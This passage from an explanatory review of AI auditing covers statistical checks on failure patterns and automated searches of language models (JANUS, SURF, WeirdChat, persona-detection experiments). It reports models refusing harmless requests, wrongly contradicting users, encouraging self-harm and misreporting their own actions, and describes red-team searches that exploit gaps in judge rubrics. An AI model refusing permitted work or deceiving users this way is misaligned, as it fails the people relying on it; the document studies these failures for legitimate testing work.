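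The reports also describe only failures, so they can mislead in the same way as the slice of misclassified zebras. Cabrera and colleagues recognise this problem, and also that the workers' explanations may be wrong, for instance if the people with clear glasses were also wearing them low on their faces. Of the ten participants, one didn't realise at first that all the reported photos were errors, and another thought the reports were hypotheses from other developers. Someone who misunderstands the reports like this could easily misjudge how common a failure is.

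Cabrera and colleagues tested whether the eight hypotheses helped to improve the model, but didn't measure how many of them were true. They retrained the model with 673 additional photos showing clear glasses or covered faces, and compared this with adding 644 ordinary photos of people with and without glasses. The photos chosen to fit the hypotheses led to better performance than the ordinary ones with almost every size of training set, although the benefit shrank as the set grew.

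This suggests that at least one of the two ideas was useful. It doesn't confirm that either idea describes a systematic failure, because the researchers measured performance on the whole test set, not separately on people with clear glasses or covered faces. The extra photos also didn't specifically target dark lenses, which half the participants had suggested.

People can describe failures for which a dataset has no labels. In a second test, Cabrera and colleagues collected 55 reports about a model that writes captions for photos of animals. Many reports mentioned frisbees, because the model often described a standing dog as holding a frisbee that wasn't there. An algorithm given only the photos and whether each caption was wrong might group the photos of standing dogs, but it couldn't identify the error in the captions.

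Reports from actual users could also reveal failures on inputs missing from the test set. The glasses experiment didn't test this, because the workers saw only errors that the researchers had already identified. The method also depends on people recognising mistakes. Participants thought it would work for image captions or pedestrian detection, but not for most financial data, which people find hard to judge by eye.

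### Tests suggested by a language model

With text, people can write new inputs themselves. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives them a checklist for testing a model's behaviour. This can remind testers of obvious cases, but Rastogi and colleagues point out that it doesn't help them discover behaviour they haven't thought of.

AdaTest, introduced by Ribeiro and Lundberg in 2022, uses a language model to suggest tests for a target model. A person starts with a few examples, and the language model proposes similar ones. The person discards unsuitable suggestions, judges the target model's answers and sorts the tests into topics. The language model bases its next suggestions on these decisions and the target's answers. The language model does much of the test writing, while the person decides what counts as a failure.

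This process could narrow the search because each suggestion resembles existing tests. An auditor who starts with complaints about hotels, for example, may get many more of them. Rastogi and colleagues also note that users can't see what the language model considers similar, and that its suggestions probably won't reflect the variety of real inputs. These concerns are inferred from the tool's design and don't measure how many failures an auditor would miss as a result.

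Rastogi and colleagues designed a new version, AdaTest++, to give people more control. Users can describe the tests they want in their own words, for example by asking for sentences that speak positively about immigration. A diagram shows the topics so far and the number of passed and failed tests in each, which makes it easier to notice topics with few tests. Users can also mark an answer as "Not Sure" and return to it later. This is useful because their idea of a failure can change as they see more examples, so they may judge similar answers differently.

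To learn how experts search, the researchers watched six people with more than seven years' experience in the social effects of algorithms. The participants tested a model that labels text as positive or negative. One asked AdaTest++ for controversial topics from Reddit, sarcastic film reviews and religious stereotypes. Another remembered earlier research showing that models have trouble with negation. A third began with clearly positive and negative sentences, found no failures, and moved on to sentences that were only slightly positive.

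Experts can thus use knowledge that isn't in any dataset, including which failures would matter to people. This knowledge is also a source of analyst bias, because someone who searches for known problems is more likely to find those than a new one. Each expert first spent 20 minutes searching without examples, then another 20 building on failures the researchers had supplied. Because everyone did the tasks in this order, and the second task was to extend the examples, the sessions can't show how strongly known failures anchor a search.

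The researchers turned the experts' strategies into templates for less experienced users. Practitioners then used AdaTest++ to test GPT-3 on question answering and a commercial sentiment classifier from Microsoft's Azure. Together they found failures on 26 topics. Earlier formal audits had also found some of these failures, which is good evidence that they were real. Others had received little attention before. Nobody knows how many other failures these models had, so the number of topics doesn't show what share of them the practitioners found.

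The numbers of passed and failed tests in a topic don't show how often the model fails on it either, because testers look for failures. If a tester keeps asking for variations on a sentence the model got wrong, 15 of the 20 tests in a topic may fail even though the model handles most sentences on that topic well.

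## Statistical checks on failure patterns chosen after the fact

An analyst who compares many groups and reports the worst one will usually overstate how bad it is, even with a fair sample of inputs, because that group ranked worst partly by chance.

### Why the largest gap overstates the true one

Suppose an auditor compares 20 slices of 50 prompts each, and the chatbot's true failure rate is 12% in every slice. By chance, the highest observed rate among the 20 will be about 21% on average. If the auditor then tests that slice on new prompts, the rate will fall back to around 12%.

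Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that it is strongest when many candidates are close together. If one of the 20 slices had a true failure rate of 40%, it would almost always have the highest observed rate. Luck would then play little part in its selection, so its observed rate would be about right on average.

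*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several ways to measure the overstatement. Suppose one slice has a true failure rate of 15% and the others 12%, but one of the others has the highest measured rate, at 21%. The measured rate is 6 points above the highest true rate and 9 points above the selected slice's own true rate. The 9-point difference matters more to a developer about to spend money fixing that slice.

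The simplest remedy is to widen the confidence intervals. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of error equally among the slices, so with 20 slices each gets a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one. The interval for the worst slice is then valid whichever slice that is, but it is about one and a half times as wide. Zrnic and Fithian's method widens the interval less because it focuses on the slices that could plausibly have ranked worst. When one slice is far worse than the rest, its interval is close to the ordinary one. The method also works when the estimates for different slices are correlated, as they are when slices share examples.

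### Permutation tests and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one. The analyst keeps the model's errors as they are, randomly reassigns examples to the slice many times, and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of these random assignments with a gap at least as large as the observed one. For the chatbot that fails on 120 of 1,000 prompts, a slice of 50 with 11 failures has a p-value of about 0.03, if the analyst counts only gaps where the slice fails more often than the other prompts.

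The test assumes that errors are equally likely to fall on any example if the property doesn't matter. If ten of the 50 prompts are rewordings of the same question, the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, and the p-value will probably be too small.

An analyst who tests many properties also has to correct for their number. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values of all *L* properties from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *r* at which

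*p*_(r) ≤ *q* × *r* / *L*

It then reports the *r* properties with the smallest p-values. Here *q* is the false discovery rate the analyst is willing to accept. The table shows an invented example with five properties and *q* = 0.05.

| Rank | Property of the prompt | p-value | Limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains a prohibition | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | Is longer than most | 0.023 | 0.02 | Yes |
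| 3 | Mentions a date | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | Contains a spelling mistake | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | Ends with a question mark | 0.610 | 0.05 | No |

The second p-value is above its limit, but the procedure still reports that property because the third p-value meets its limit. Without a correction, the analyst would report four properties. A Bonferroni correction, which applies the limit of 0.01 to every property, would leave only the first. Bonferroni is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false report, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average share of reports that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related only in certain ways.

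*L* has to include every property the analyst considered. If these five were the best of 100, the limits would run from 0.0005 to 0.0025, and the analyst could report none of them. The students in Zgraggen and colleagues' study made four unreported comparisons for every finding they reported, so a correction based on their reports alone would have been far too weak.

Duplicate patterns can also weaken the correction. If one real failure appears on the list in five versions, all five will have small p-values. The next pattern is then tested against the limit for rank 6 instead of rank 2. That limit is three times as high, so a pattern that arose by chance is more likely to pass.

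### Correcting a search while it runs

SliceFinder creates new slices as it goes, so the number of tests isn't known in advance. Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in *α‐investing* (2008). The program starts with a small budget for false alarms, such as 0.05, uses some of it on each test, and gains more whenever it makes a discovery. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) contrasts this with alpha-spending, a relative of the Bonferroni correction in which the budget can only shrink.

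SliceFinder risks its whole budget on every test. It starts with the slices that have the fewest conditions and the most examples because it assumes that most real problems will turn up early. If it tested the five properties in the order of the table, it would report the first four. But if it tested the question marks first, that test would fail and use up the budget, so it could report none of the others. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that alpha-investing may have to stop testing early.

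Alpha-investing offers a weaker guarantee than Benjamini–Hochberg, as Foster and Stine acknowledge. With *V* for the number of false discoveries and *R* for the number of all discoveries, the two procedures limit different quantities:

false discovery rate = E(*V* / *R*), counting the share as 0 when *R* = 0

marginal false discovery rate = E(*V*) / E(*R*)

where E stands for the average over many audits. Suppose half of all audits return one slice, which is false, and the other half return 19 slices, all real. An audit then returns 0.5 false slices and 10 slices in total on average, so the marginal rate is 5%. The ordinary false discovery rate is 50%, because half of the audits report nothing true. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two rates can differ greatly when results vary a lot.

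Chung and colleagues found that alpha-investing identified slices in the census data slightly more accurately than Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. In their view, its main advantage is that it works in an interactive search.

However, SliceFinder undermines the correction by testing only slices whose observed effect size is already large enough. The slices it discards before testing don't count toward the correction. Among 1,000 slices of 50 examples with no real effect, about two would reach an effect size of 0.4 by chance. An effect that large would have a p-value of about 0.002 or less, so SliceFinder would probably report both. This matters less for slices with thousands of examples, where chance hardly ever produces such a large effect.

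### How JANUS uses decoys

An auditor can avoid the problem of an unknown number of tests by fixing the list of properties in advance. Repantis and colleagues built their procedure, JANUS, around such a list. It works as follows:

1. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the examples without looking at the errors that will be used to test them. For a numerical property such as question length, the researchers used the median as the cut-off, so they couldn't pick the cut-off that gave the largest gap.
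2. The auditor divides the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set.
3. For each property, JANUS calculates the gap in the discovery set, meaning the error rate of the examples with the property minus that of the examples without it.
4. JANUS creates decoys. It picks a property at random and shuffles its yes and no labels among the examples, keeping the number of each. Any gap that a decoy shows is due to chance.
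5. JANUS compares the real properties with the decoys to set a threshold for the size of the gap, in either direction.
6. JANUS checks the properties that reach the threshold on the held-out set. It confirms a property if the gap has the same direction there and is at least 10 points, and if both groups have enough examples.

To choose the threshold τ, JANUS estimates the false discovery proportion, the share of selected properties that are false:

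estimated proportion = (*L* / *K*) × *D*(τ) / max(1, *R*(τ))

Here *L* is the number of real properties, *K* is the number of decoys, and *R*(τ) and *D*(τ) are how many of each have a gap of at least τ. Suppose an auditor has 10 real properties and 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 8 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. Since 4% of the decoys reach the threshold, about 0.4 of the 10 real properties should reach it by chance. The estimated proportion is 0.4 divided by 6, or 6.7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no more than 10%.

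This is an estimate and doesn't guarantee that the false discovery rate stays below 10%. With only 100 decoys, for example, all of them could easily fall short of a gap that chance would produce once in 200 tries. The estimate would then be zero, although a real property could still reach that gap by luck.

### The audits of Claude Haiku 4.5

Repantis and colleagues used JANUS to audit Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. In the first audit, the model answered 160 questions that each required finding a renewal code in a set of linked tables. The researchers made some questions harder on purpose. Getting from a project to its code took one lookup in half of the questions and three in the other half. The researchers also varied whether the question named the project or only a staff member's badge, whether the tables contained confusingly similar rows, where the needed rows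 appeared and how the tables were formatted.

The model answered 102 questions correctly. JANUS tested these five properties and five combinations of them, and confirmed six patterns.

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap in discovery set | Gap in held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Three lookups, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
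| Three lookups, indirect question, similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups, similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Three lookups, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six patterns involve three lookups, so they probably reflect a single weakness. In several wrong answers, the model gave an intermediate result, such as a vendor's name, as if it had stopped partway. In the sixth pattern, the model made fewer errors when the needed rows came late in the tables. Repantis and colleagues don't expect that result to hold beyond this experiment.

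The three largest gaps in the discovery set all shrank in the held-out set, while the three smallest grew. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, although the six gaps aren't independent, because the properties overlap. The split also influenced which patterns JANUS confirmed. When the researchers divided the same answers in 200 ways, JANUS confirmed the effect of three lookups every time, but the effect of combining all three difficulties only 132 times.

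Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* = 0.10 selected the same six patterns. Testing each property separately at the 5% level, without correction, selected only four. Benjamini–Hochberg can be more lenient than an ordinary test when many properties matter, because its limit rises with rank and is 0.06 at rank 6 of 10. With *q* = 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg selected only two. A stricter permutation test, which compared each gap with the largest gap in each shuffled audit, selected three.

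The other two audits used public benchmarks. MuSiQue contains questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 66 of 150 wrong. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the model got 59 of 115 wrong. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2 and confirmed none. The permutation tests and Benjamini–Hochberg didn't select any either.

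SliceLine, by contrast, returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%. These groups are compatible with the JANUS results, because SliceLine could combine several properties and JANUS didn't test those combinations. But there is reason to doubt at least the LongBench v2 group with a 93% error rate. One of its three conditions was a low density of names and similar phrases. In a separate analysis with a different split, Repantis and colleagues found that questions with a high density had an error rate 36 points lower in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the held-out set.

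That property's p-value was 0.008, so it would have counted as a finding if it had been the only property tested. With 34 properties, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.003 for Benjamini–Hochberg to select it alone at *q* = 0.10. The property failed both this correction and the held-out check. The 5-point gap could still be real, but it is much smaller than the first estimate.

### False reports, missed failures and blank results

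Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling each audit's errors 50,000 times. The table shows how often each method still reported at least one pattern, with *q* = 0.10 for both methods.

| Audit | JANUS, before held-out check | JANUS, after | Benjamini–Hochberg, before held-out check | Benjamini–Hochberg, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
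| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS reported false patterns more often in all three audits. Using more decoys helped; on LongBench v2, the chance of a false confirmation fell from about 17% with 41 decoys to 4% with 1,000. Exact permutation p-values are available for yes-or-no properties like these, so an auditor could simply combine them with Benjamini–Hochberg and a held-out check. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better. Fixing the properties in advance and checking them on new data are probably the more valuable parts of their procedure.

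JANUS makes few false reports, but the same strictness causes it to miss real failures. The researchers simulated audits in which one property raised the error rate from a base of 40%. With the sample sizes of the first two audits, JANUS confirmed that property 80% of the time only if the error rate rose by 36 to 37 percentage points, to about 77%. With the LongBench v2 sample, which had only 55 examples in the discovery set, the rise had to be 46 to 47 points. If half of those 55 examples have a property, chance alone typically moves the gap in error rate between examples with and without it by about 13 points in either direction.

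More examples would help JANUS find large and moderate gaps, but not small ones, because the held-out gap must be at least 10 points. A property with a true gap of exactly 10 points would fall below this threshold in about half of all held-out sets, however large they were. A larger held-out set would make a property with a true gap of 5 points less likely to be confirmed.

An audit that confirms no failure pattern may therefore have missed a real one. The results for MuSiQue and LongBench v2 are compatible with error rates that differ by 20 points between long and short questions. They also don't cover properties that weren't on the list, or combinations like those SliceLine returned. A developer who reads such a result should ask how large a gap the audit could have detected.

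Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who choose each test based on the last one. Finding a failure proves that a model isn't robust, but they show mathematically that passing the tests can certify a model only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a weak group whenever one exists. Few auditors could be sure of that after a few dozen prompts.

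### Testing hypotheses that keep changing

JANUS needs a fixed list, but people and language models often think of a new hypothesis after seeing the latest answers. They also tend to keep testing until the result looks clear. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when testing works this way. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every prompt and is willing to continue forever will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no failure to find.

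Zhou and colleagues propose a test that works like a bet against the model. Suppose the claim is that the chatbot fails on at most 12% of prompts of a certain kind, and the auditor suspects a rate of 40%. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies it by 0.40 / 0.12 = 3.33 after each failure and by 0.60 / 0.88 = 0.68 after each success. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Three failures and one success would bring the total to about $25, so the auditor could stop and reject the claim after four prompts.

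The auditor may also switch to another kind of prompt partway through and keep the winnings. Reaching $20 then shows that the model is weak on at least one of the groups tested, but not necessarily which one. In some of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used similar bets to check hypotheses proposed by language models. In one task, the language model searched for dishes for which a target model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it searched for prompts that make an image generator favour cats of a certain colour. The researchers then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They had no complete list of true patterns, so they counted a pattern as a false discovery if the new queries didn't support it.

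Without statistical checks, most of the methods reported more false patterns than true ones. On the text tasks, average false discovery rates ranged from 27% for an investigator agent that kept a research log to 93% for asking the target model about its behaviour. On the image tasks, they ranged from 51% to 67%.

The researchers then applied a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses the final amount of each bet, called an e-value, instead of a p-value. It reports the *k* hypotheses with the largest e-values, for the highest *k* at which

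*k* × *E*_(k) / *K* ≥ 1 / α

where *E*_(k) is the *k*-th largest e-value, *K* the maximum number of hypotheses and α the accepted false discovery rate. This brought the false discovery rates down to 2% or less on text and 7% to 19% on images, but the methods also lost 36% of their true discoveries on average.

Part of the loss arises because the auditor has to set *K* before starting. With α = 0.10 and *K* = 30, a single discovery needs an e-value of 300, even if the language model tests only 12 hypotheses. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested, so the same discovery would need only about 120. To keep the guarantee valid, one version hides the target's answers from the language model and shows it only a rough category for each e-value when it chooses what to test next.

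DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run on both text and images, with a false discovery rate of 1% or less. A similar betting method that sets *K* in advance averaged just over four, and the best of the original methods with the added e-value check averaged about three. When the task was to find out when an image model draws correct mirror images, however, DISCO made only about one true discovery per run, no more than some of the simpler methods with the same check.

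### Valid differences and vague descriptions

A hypothesis stated in words can pass a statistical test and still be an inaccurate description. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this, using a program that compares a language model with a modified version and describes how their behaviour differs.

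The program groups prompts on related subjects into contexts and collects answers from both models. For each context, a language model reads 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and one answer to a held-out prompt, but not the identity of the model that wrote the answer. It scores, from 0 to 100, how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the first model. After many judgements, the program tests whether the scores separate the two models and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with *q* = 0.05 across all contexts.

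To test this, Pope and colleagues instructed a version of Google's Gemini to adopt each of 36 personas, one at a time. One persona was interested in acquiring power, for example, and another believed in Hinduism. For each persona, they used prompts from 35 contexts about other subjects, and they ran the whole experiment four times.

On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, and the second language model's scores separated the two models' answers well (average AUC 0.94). Another language model judged whether each hypothesis named the planted persona, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. By its judgment, every run produced at least one hypothesis that named the persona, but only 65% of contexts did. About a third of the hypotheses that passed therefore described a real difference without identifying its cause.

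The average also hides large differences between personas. For the wish to influence the world, 88% of contexts named the persona, but for opposition to LGBTQ rights only 10% did (three or four of the 35). Pope and colleagues think the model was reluctant to express such views. If so, some descriptions may have been vague because the persona barely showed in the answers. A developer who didn't know what to look for would still have to pick out those few hypotheses from more than 30 others that also passed.

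Hypotheses that named the persona separated the models better, with an average AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the rest. AUC can therefore help the developer choose which hypotheses to read first, but the two groups overlap too much for AUC alone to identify the ones that name the persona.

The instruction that planted the persona may also have made the test easier. It told the modified model to present the opinions as its own, while the original model often replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. A hypothesis that described only this difference could probably pass the test for almost any persona. Comparing two models given the same instruction but different personas would show how much of the result depends on this difference.

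Many of the hypotheses also combine several claims, and the test doesn't check them separately. For example, the hypothesis that the modified model is more hostile and writes shorter sentences can pass because the sentences are shorter, even if the model is no more hostile. Pope and colleagues recognise that a hypothesis can pass without every part of it being accurate. An auditor interested in one part, such as hostility, should test it on its own.

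The program can still find side effects that a standard test misses. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in a Llama model by editing its internal weights. A yes-or-no questionnaire showed almost no change in the model's personality. The program's hypotheses, however, described a model that often drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics and even presented entertainers as political figures. One edit had changed a historical figure's last place of residence to Tirana, the Albanian capital, which probably explains the drift.

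In another comparison, the modified model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses based on prompts about personality and values passed in any of three runs. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that the program doesn't report differences that aren't there. The result is reassuring, but the test could have missed small differences, because the first hypothesis to pass would have needed an AUC of about 0.60. When the prompts asked the models to complete sentences from Wikipedia, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed, and most of these described vaguer or less accurate completions.

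The number of confirmed hypotheses also depends on which language model checks them. For the edited Llama model, an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with the usual checker, but 14 passed when the researchers repeated the process with a Gemini model.

Finally, the program condenses the confirmed hypotheses into a short list of themes, such as a greater willingness to justify harm. This list is easier to read than dozens of long hypotheses, but the program doesn't test the themes. Pope and colleagues suggest testing them in future with the same blinded comparison they use for the hypotheses.

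## Searches of current language models, where the true failures are unknown

A developer who has released a chatbot usually has no list of its failures and no fixed set of examples that covers its users' requests. But a program can easily write thousands of new prompts and look for bad answers. Several such programs published in 2026 work in much the same way. One language model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. The program then writes more prompts like those that led to the worst answers. At the end it groups similar failures, and the researchers send the same prompts to the target many more times to estimate how often each failure occurs. AdaTest uses a similar cycle but leaves the judging to a person.

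The starting instructions limit what such a search can find. A hypothesis might link a chatbot behaviour, such as writing unneeded code, to a trigger, such as formal language in the prompt. An auditor who already worries about unneeded code can describe it to the judge, so the program only has to find the triggers. Finding a behaviour that nobody has thought of is harder, because the judge has to detect the failure without a description of it.

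### Finding triggers for a known behaviour

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SURF, which searches for triggers of a behaviour described in a written rubric, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. SURF builds its prompts from attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", drawn from the prompts used to train Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

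In the first round, SURF draws up to five attributes at random for each of about 360 prompts, and a language model writes prompts that fit them. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. SURF keeps the answers with the highest scores and gives each attribute *a* the weight

*w*(*a*) = Σ_j *s*_j × 1[*a* ∈ *A*_j]

where *s*_j is the score of kept answer *j*, *A*_j is the set of attributes behind its prompt, and the last term is 1 if *a* belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. In later rounds, SURF draws attributes in proportion to their weights. If an attribute appears behind two kept answers with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is 170, and SURF draws it almost three times as often as an attribute behind a single answer with a score of 60.

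An attribute behind none of the kept answers gets a weight of zero. After the first round, a search can therefore only recombine attributes that had some early success, so its results depend partly on luck at the start. For this reason, Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

They tested leading models from late 2025, along with Tülu 3. For each model and behaviour, they pooled the answers from all the searches and took the top 75. The table shows the percentage of these that violated the rubric.

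| Behaviour | Tülu 3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 97 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | 100 | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 85 | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| Unneeded code | 47 | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
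| Unneeded maths | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

With the usual settings, these percentages describe the worst 75 of roughly 27,000 to 81,000 answers, so they aren't failure rates in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means only that SURF found at least 75 violations. Murray and colleagues point out that the low figures for maths could mean either that the models rarely make this mistake or that SURF is bad at finding it. Tülu 3 has the highest figure for three of the five behaviours, but SURF may have had an advantage with that model, because the attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts.

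Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the targets. It had by far the lowest figure for refusals, possibly because it rated its own refusals as justified. But only Tülu 3 had a higher figure for unneeded code, so Opus 4.5 didn't rate itself leniently on every measure.

To test whether the failures were one-offs, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from a search, reworded each in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. Apart from the maths failures, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives in its own apps, lowered the rates much more. Some of the failures may therefore be rare in those apps but common for developers who access the model directly.

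The trigger for a failure can be hard to describe. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". They found no clear rule for which wordings triggered the failure. Their count includes one version that asks whether 2+5 is *not* equal to 7, for which "no" is the right answer.

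### Tracing failures to training data

Companies rarely publish the data they use to train their leading models. Murray and colleagues therefore looked for causes of failure in Tülu 3, whose developers released all 940,000 examples from the first stage of its instruction training. They wrote a second program, TURF, which starts from a single failed answer. A language model lists ten attributes of the answer without seeing the rubric, and another picks out those most responsible for the failure. For each attribute picked, TURF finds the 1,000 closest matches among the attributes of the training answers. It then counts how often each kind of attribute occurs in the prompts for those answers. The suspected trigger is whichever attribute of the failed prompt has the highest count.

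Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unneeded code when a prompt used formal language. TURF found formal, elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. This count alone is weak evidence, because an attribute common throughout the training data will also be common among the matches. Stronger evidence comes from the word "elucidate", which occurs about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

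Changing the training data provides stronger evidence. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to also reject true claims in the same format, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims. Both changes reduced how often the models rejected true claims, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

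These new models didn't go through the full reinforcement learning that normally follows. In Tülu 3 itself, the later training stages strengthened some learned behaviors and weakened others, so it is hard to predict how large the effect would be in a finished model.

The researchers also tested a suspected trigger on new questions. In some of Tülu 3's training examples, the task is to extract facts from a text and answer with a single word. When the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results for Qwen2, a model trained on different data, hardly changed, so the drop was probably not due to the new layout making the questions harder.

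None of these experiments explains why Haiku rejects correct sums. A link to the training data remains a plausible guess for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

### A catalogue of strange answers

SURF's developers audited a few behaviours in detail, while Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searched more widely. Its paper *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) was published with more than 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. The researchers looked for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, false accounts of the model's own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation.

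One kind of search used access to a model's internals to develop prompts step by step towards a behaviour. The other generated and tested many prompts without such access. Each test used a single user prompt, so the catalogue doesn't cover failures that appear only in long conversations.

Some of the behaviour is fairly harmless, such as making up a name for the user, but some is dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. The transcripts form over 1,300 patterns, which are clusters of similar prompts rather than independent weaknesses. The total depends on how finely the researchers divided the prompts, and one behaviour can appear in many patterns.

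Chowdhury and colleagues then collected many new answers to the prompts in each pattern. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others almost every time. These rates apply to the prompts in the catalogue, not to every prompt that fits a pattern's description. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The trigger could be the moral dilemma or the prompt's unusual layout with tagged sections, and the only way to find out which is to test new prompts.

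Like SURF, WeirdChat mainly finds new triggers for behaviours that someone has already described, because the judge follows a rubric. But its five areas are broad, so individual patterns can still be surprising. Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model rank the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were, which helps readers decide where to start.

### When the judge is wrong

A search favours outputs that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. For example, Chowdhury and colleagues' first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They found that searches often exploit such gaps in a rubric, especially when real examples of the behaviour are hard to produce.

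SURF's rubric for wrongly contradicting the user contains a faulty example. It treats "When did Eli Whitney invent the light bulb?" as a plausible question and penalises the model for denying that he did. Whitney invented the cotton gin, so the denial is correct, although the rest of the sample answer isn't. A judge that follows this example might penalise correct answers about inventions, a subject on which Tülu 3 had a real weakness.

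Even a judge without such gaps raises many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1% of responses show it. The judge recognises 95% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of the others (its specificity). Out of 10,000 responses, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
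| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 392 alarms are right, or 24%. The judge would also report a rate of 3.9%, nearly four times the true one. An auditor who knows how accurate the judge is can correct the rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0392 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But the correction is sensitive to small errors. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 97% when it was really 96%, the corrected rate would be about 2%, twice the true rate.

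The judge would need a specificity of about 99.9% for nine out of ten alarms to be right. To be 95% confident that the judge reached this level, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 responses without the behaviour and find no false alarms.

Resampling helps if the judge's errors are random. If a prompt produces the behaviour half the time, about 97% of the same judge's alarms on that prompt will be right. But resampling can't expose a gap in the rubric. If a prompt leads the target to recommend ice packs and the judge always counts these as self-harm, the failure will seem to occur in nearly every answer. A second judge with the same rubric would catch most of the first judge's random mistakes, but it would probably also count ice packs as self-harm.

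Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people read transcripts found by a search that used a draft rubric. When a person's verdict differed from the judge's, a language model revised the rubric, and the team repeated the process until the verdicts consistently matched. This tests the rubric where the search is most likely to exploit it. It is probably worse at revealing real cases that the judge misses, because a search guided by the judge is unlikely to find them. The judge was also Gemma 4 31B, one of the six models in the catalogue, so it may have shared some of that target's blind spots.

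### Grouping wrong answers

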